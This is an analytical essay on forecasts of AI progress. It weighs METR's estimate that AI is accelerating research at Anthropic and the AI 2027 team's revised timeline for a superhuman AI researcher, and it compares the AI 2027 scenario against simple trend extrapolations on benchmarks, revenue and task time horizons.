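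METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Progress has sped up by 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The *AI 2027* team derived the same figure from the report. If the same 80% applied to the estimate for all developers, the figure would be 1.3.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

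Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term marks the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The team calculated that in November 2026, 19 months after the scenario was published, AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had projected for month 24. On this measure, progress was 24/19, or about 1.3, times as fast as in the scenario. In August, the team had rated AI's effect on software research as far behind schedule. Such a large reversal within three months is probably due more to the difficulty of measuring the effect than to a sudden change at the laboratories.

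Lifland's change was particularly large. In August, his median for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030, and his 10th percentile was June 2027. Suppose this left a 20% chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, which is generous. Raising 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four, so he had to judge the new evidence at least four times more likely if such a system was coming by then than if it wasn't. METR's central estimate might justify that, but an estimate near 1.3 would make it much harder to justify.

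The new forecast rests on several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the software speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
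| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first four are trend extrapolations, and they share much of their data. The last is a crude use of Bayes' rule that assigns a likelihood of zero to simulated futures that don't match the evidence. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match an estimated AI speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

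The filtering has a serious weakness because it keeps only the model's most unusual simulations. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model's probability of such a large speed-up by November 2026 was below 4%, so the model itself probably needs changing. The team looked for the model's mistake and suggested several candidates, but reached no firm conclusion. The February 2027 date deserves less trust than the simpler extrapolations, and the team didn't adopt it as their forecast.

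Mowshowitz (2026) reacts less strongly in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worrying that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also argues that much of the movement was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar internal pace for months. A forecaster who had already updated on those descriptions should react less to METR's report.

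### Against a trend from the same date

AI 2027 has been checked by its authors against events, but not against a rival forecast. The closest to a rival is the set of figures Todd published in March 2025 for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026. By October 2026, progress had already outpaced those figures but was slower than the scenario predicted on most measures. Judging which forecast was closer requires quantities that both predicted, and three allow at least a rough comparison.

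On SWE-Bench Verified, the scenario was less accurate than even the no-change rule. It predicted 85% for mid-2025, which was 10.5 points too high, while the starting score of 72% was only 2.5 points too low. The crowd in the AI Digest survey was also too optimistic about this benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview".

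It is unclear whether the scenario or the existing growth trend better predicted revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. If OpenAI's share was $5.6 billion, another year of the same growth gives $18 billion, which matches the scenario's figure. A larger share would put the trend closer than the scenario to the actual $20 billion, and a smaller share would put it further away. The no-change rule would have been far off in either case.

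Whether the scenario beat a simple trend on time horizons depends on which trend the analyst extends. In early 2025, the long-run trend was a doubling every seven months. Kokotajlo and colleagues later put the current doubling time at about four months, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts it at 3.5. At four months, horizons grew 1.75 times as fast as the seven-month trend. They grew 0.66 times as fast as the scenario's published graph, so the graph was about 1.5 times too fast, a slightly smaller error than the seven-month trend's. The scenario's corrected trajectory was almost exactly right. A five-month doubling trend, roughly the faster rate that Epoch AI later found from October 2024, would have been only 1.25 times too slow. It would have beaten the published graph, but an analyst in April 2025 had little data to support choosing it.

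A proper comparison would start from the AI 2027 spreadsheet of predictions and the data available on 3 April 2025. For each prediction, an analyst would fit a trend using a rule that doesn't depend on the result, then compare the trend's error on the predicted date with the scenario's. Epoch AI used a similar procedure when it tested curves on data they hadn't been fitted to. However, there are only fifteen predictions, and they share causes. If the correlation between every pair is 0.3, they provide about as much information as three independent predictions.

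Even this would compare only single numbers. To score probabilities, the analyst would need the authors' percentiles for each prediction, recorded at the time. The authors now publish percentiles for an Automated Coder, but these assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down and will be hard to score if somebody does. The milestone also depends on whom a company would rather dismiss, and outsiders can't observe that preference. Anyone could score a forecast that gave three percentiles for an ordinary benchmark result on a set date, though it would be less interesting.
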